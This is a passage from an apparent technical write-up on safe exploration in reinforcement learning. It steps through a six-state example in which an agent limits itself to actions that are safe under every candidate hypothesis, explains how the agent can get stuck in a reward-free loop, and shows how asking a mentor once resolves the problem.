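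The agent starts by choosing at random among the actions marked as safe in every hypothesis. It eventually settles in some region and learns the transitions there. These observations may rule out some hypotheses, and the agent can then also take any action marked as safe in all the remaining ones. It explores the larger region in the same way, until it has found an optimal policy or can add no more actions.

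The designer can check in advance whether this will succeed. Under each hypothesis, there are at most as many separate regions where the agent might settle as there are states, so the check takes polynomial time in the number of states and hypotheses, unlike checking learnability in general. This efficiency argument is only a sketch, and the proposal has no regret bound.

To run it on the six-state example, suppose the agent knows that "forward" is safe in every state but is unsure about the following actions. The rest of the original model is unchanged.

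| Hypothesis | "forward" in s3 | "side" in s1 | "side" in s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | to s0, pays 0 | to T, pays 0 | stays, pays 1 |
| B | stays, pays 1 | to T, pays 0 | to T, pays 0 |
| C | to s0, pays 0 | stays, pays 1 | to T, pays 0 |

First, suppose the agent considers only A and B possible. The only action it knows to be safe is "forward", so it goes around the loop. On the fourth step it moves from s3 to s0, which rules out B. Under A, "side" is safe in s3, so the agent returns to s3 and stays there. It spends seven steps without reward, compared with three under the optimal policy, so its total reward is only 4 lower, however long it runs.

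Now suppose the agent considers only A and C possible. Going forward has the same results under both, so the agent can't tell them apart however many laps it makes. It never learns that "side" in s3 is safe, and it circles forever without reward.

Caution doesn't help the agent here, because the loop gives no more reward than the trap. If A and C are equally likely, an agent that tried "side" in s3 would have an expected gain of 1/2, and if it was wrong, it would receive 0 per step, as it does in the loop. With a mentor, it would not have to guess. A mentor who knows the best policy would go forward in s1 under A and choose "side" there under C, so the agent could find out which holds by asking once in s1.
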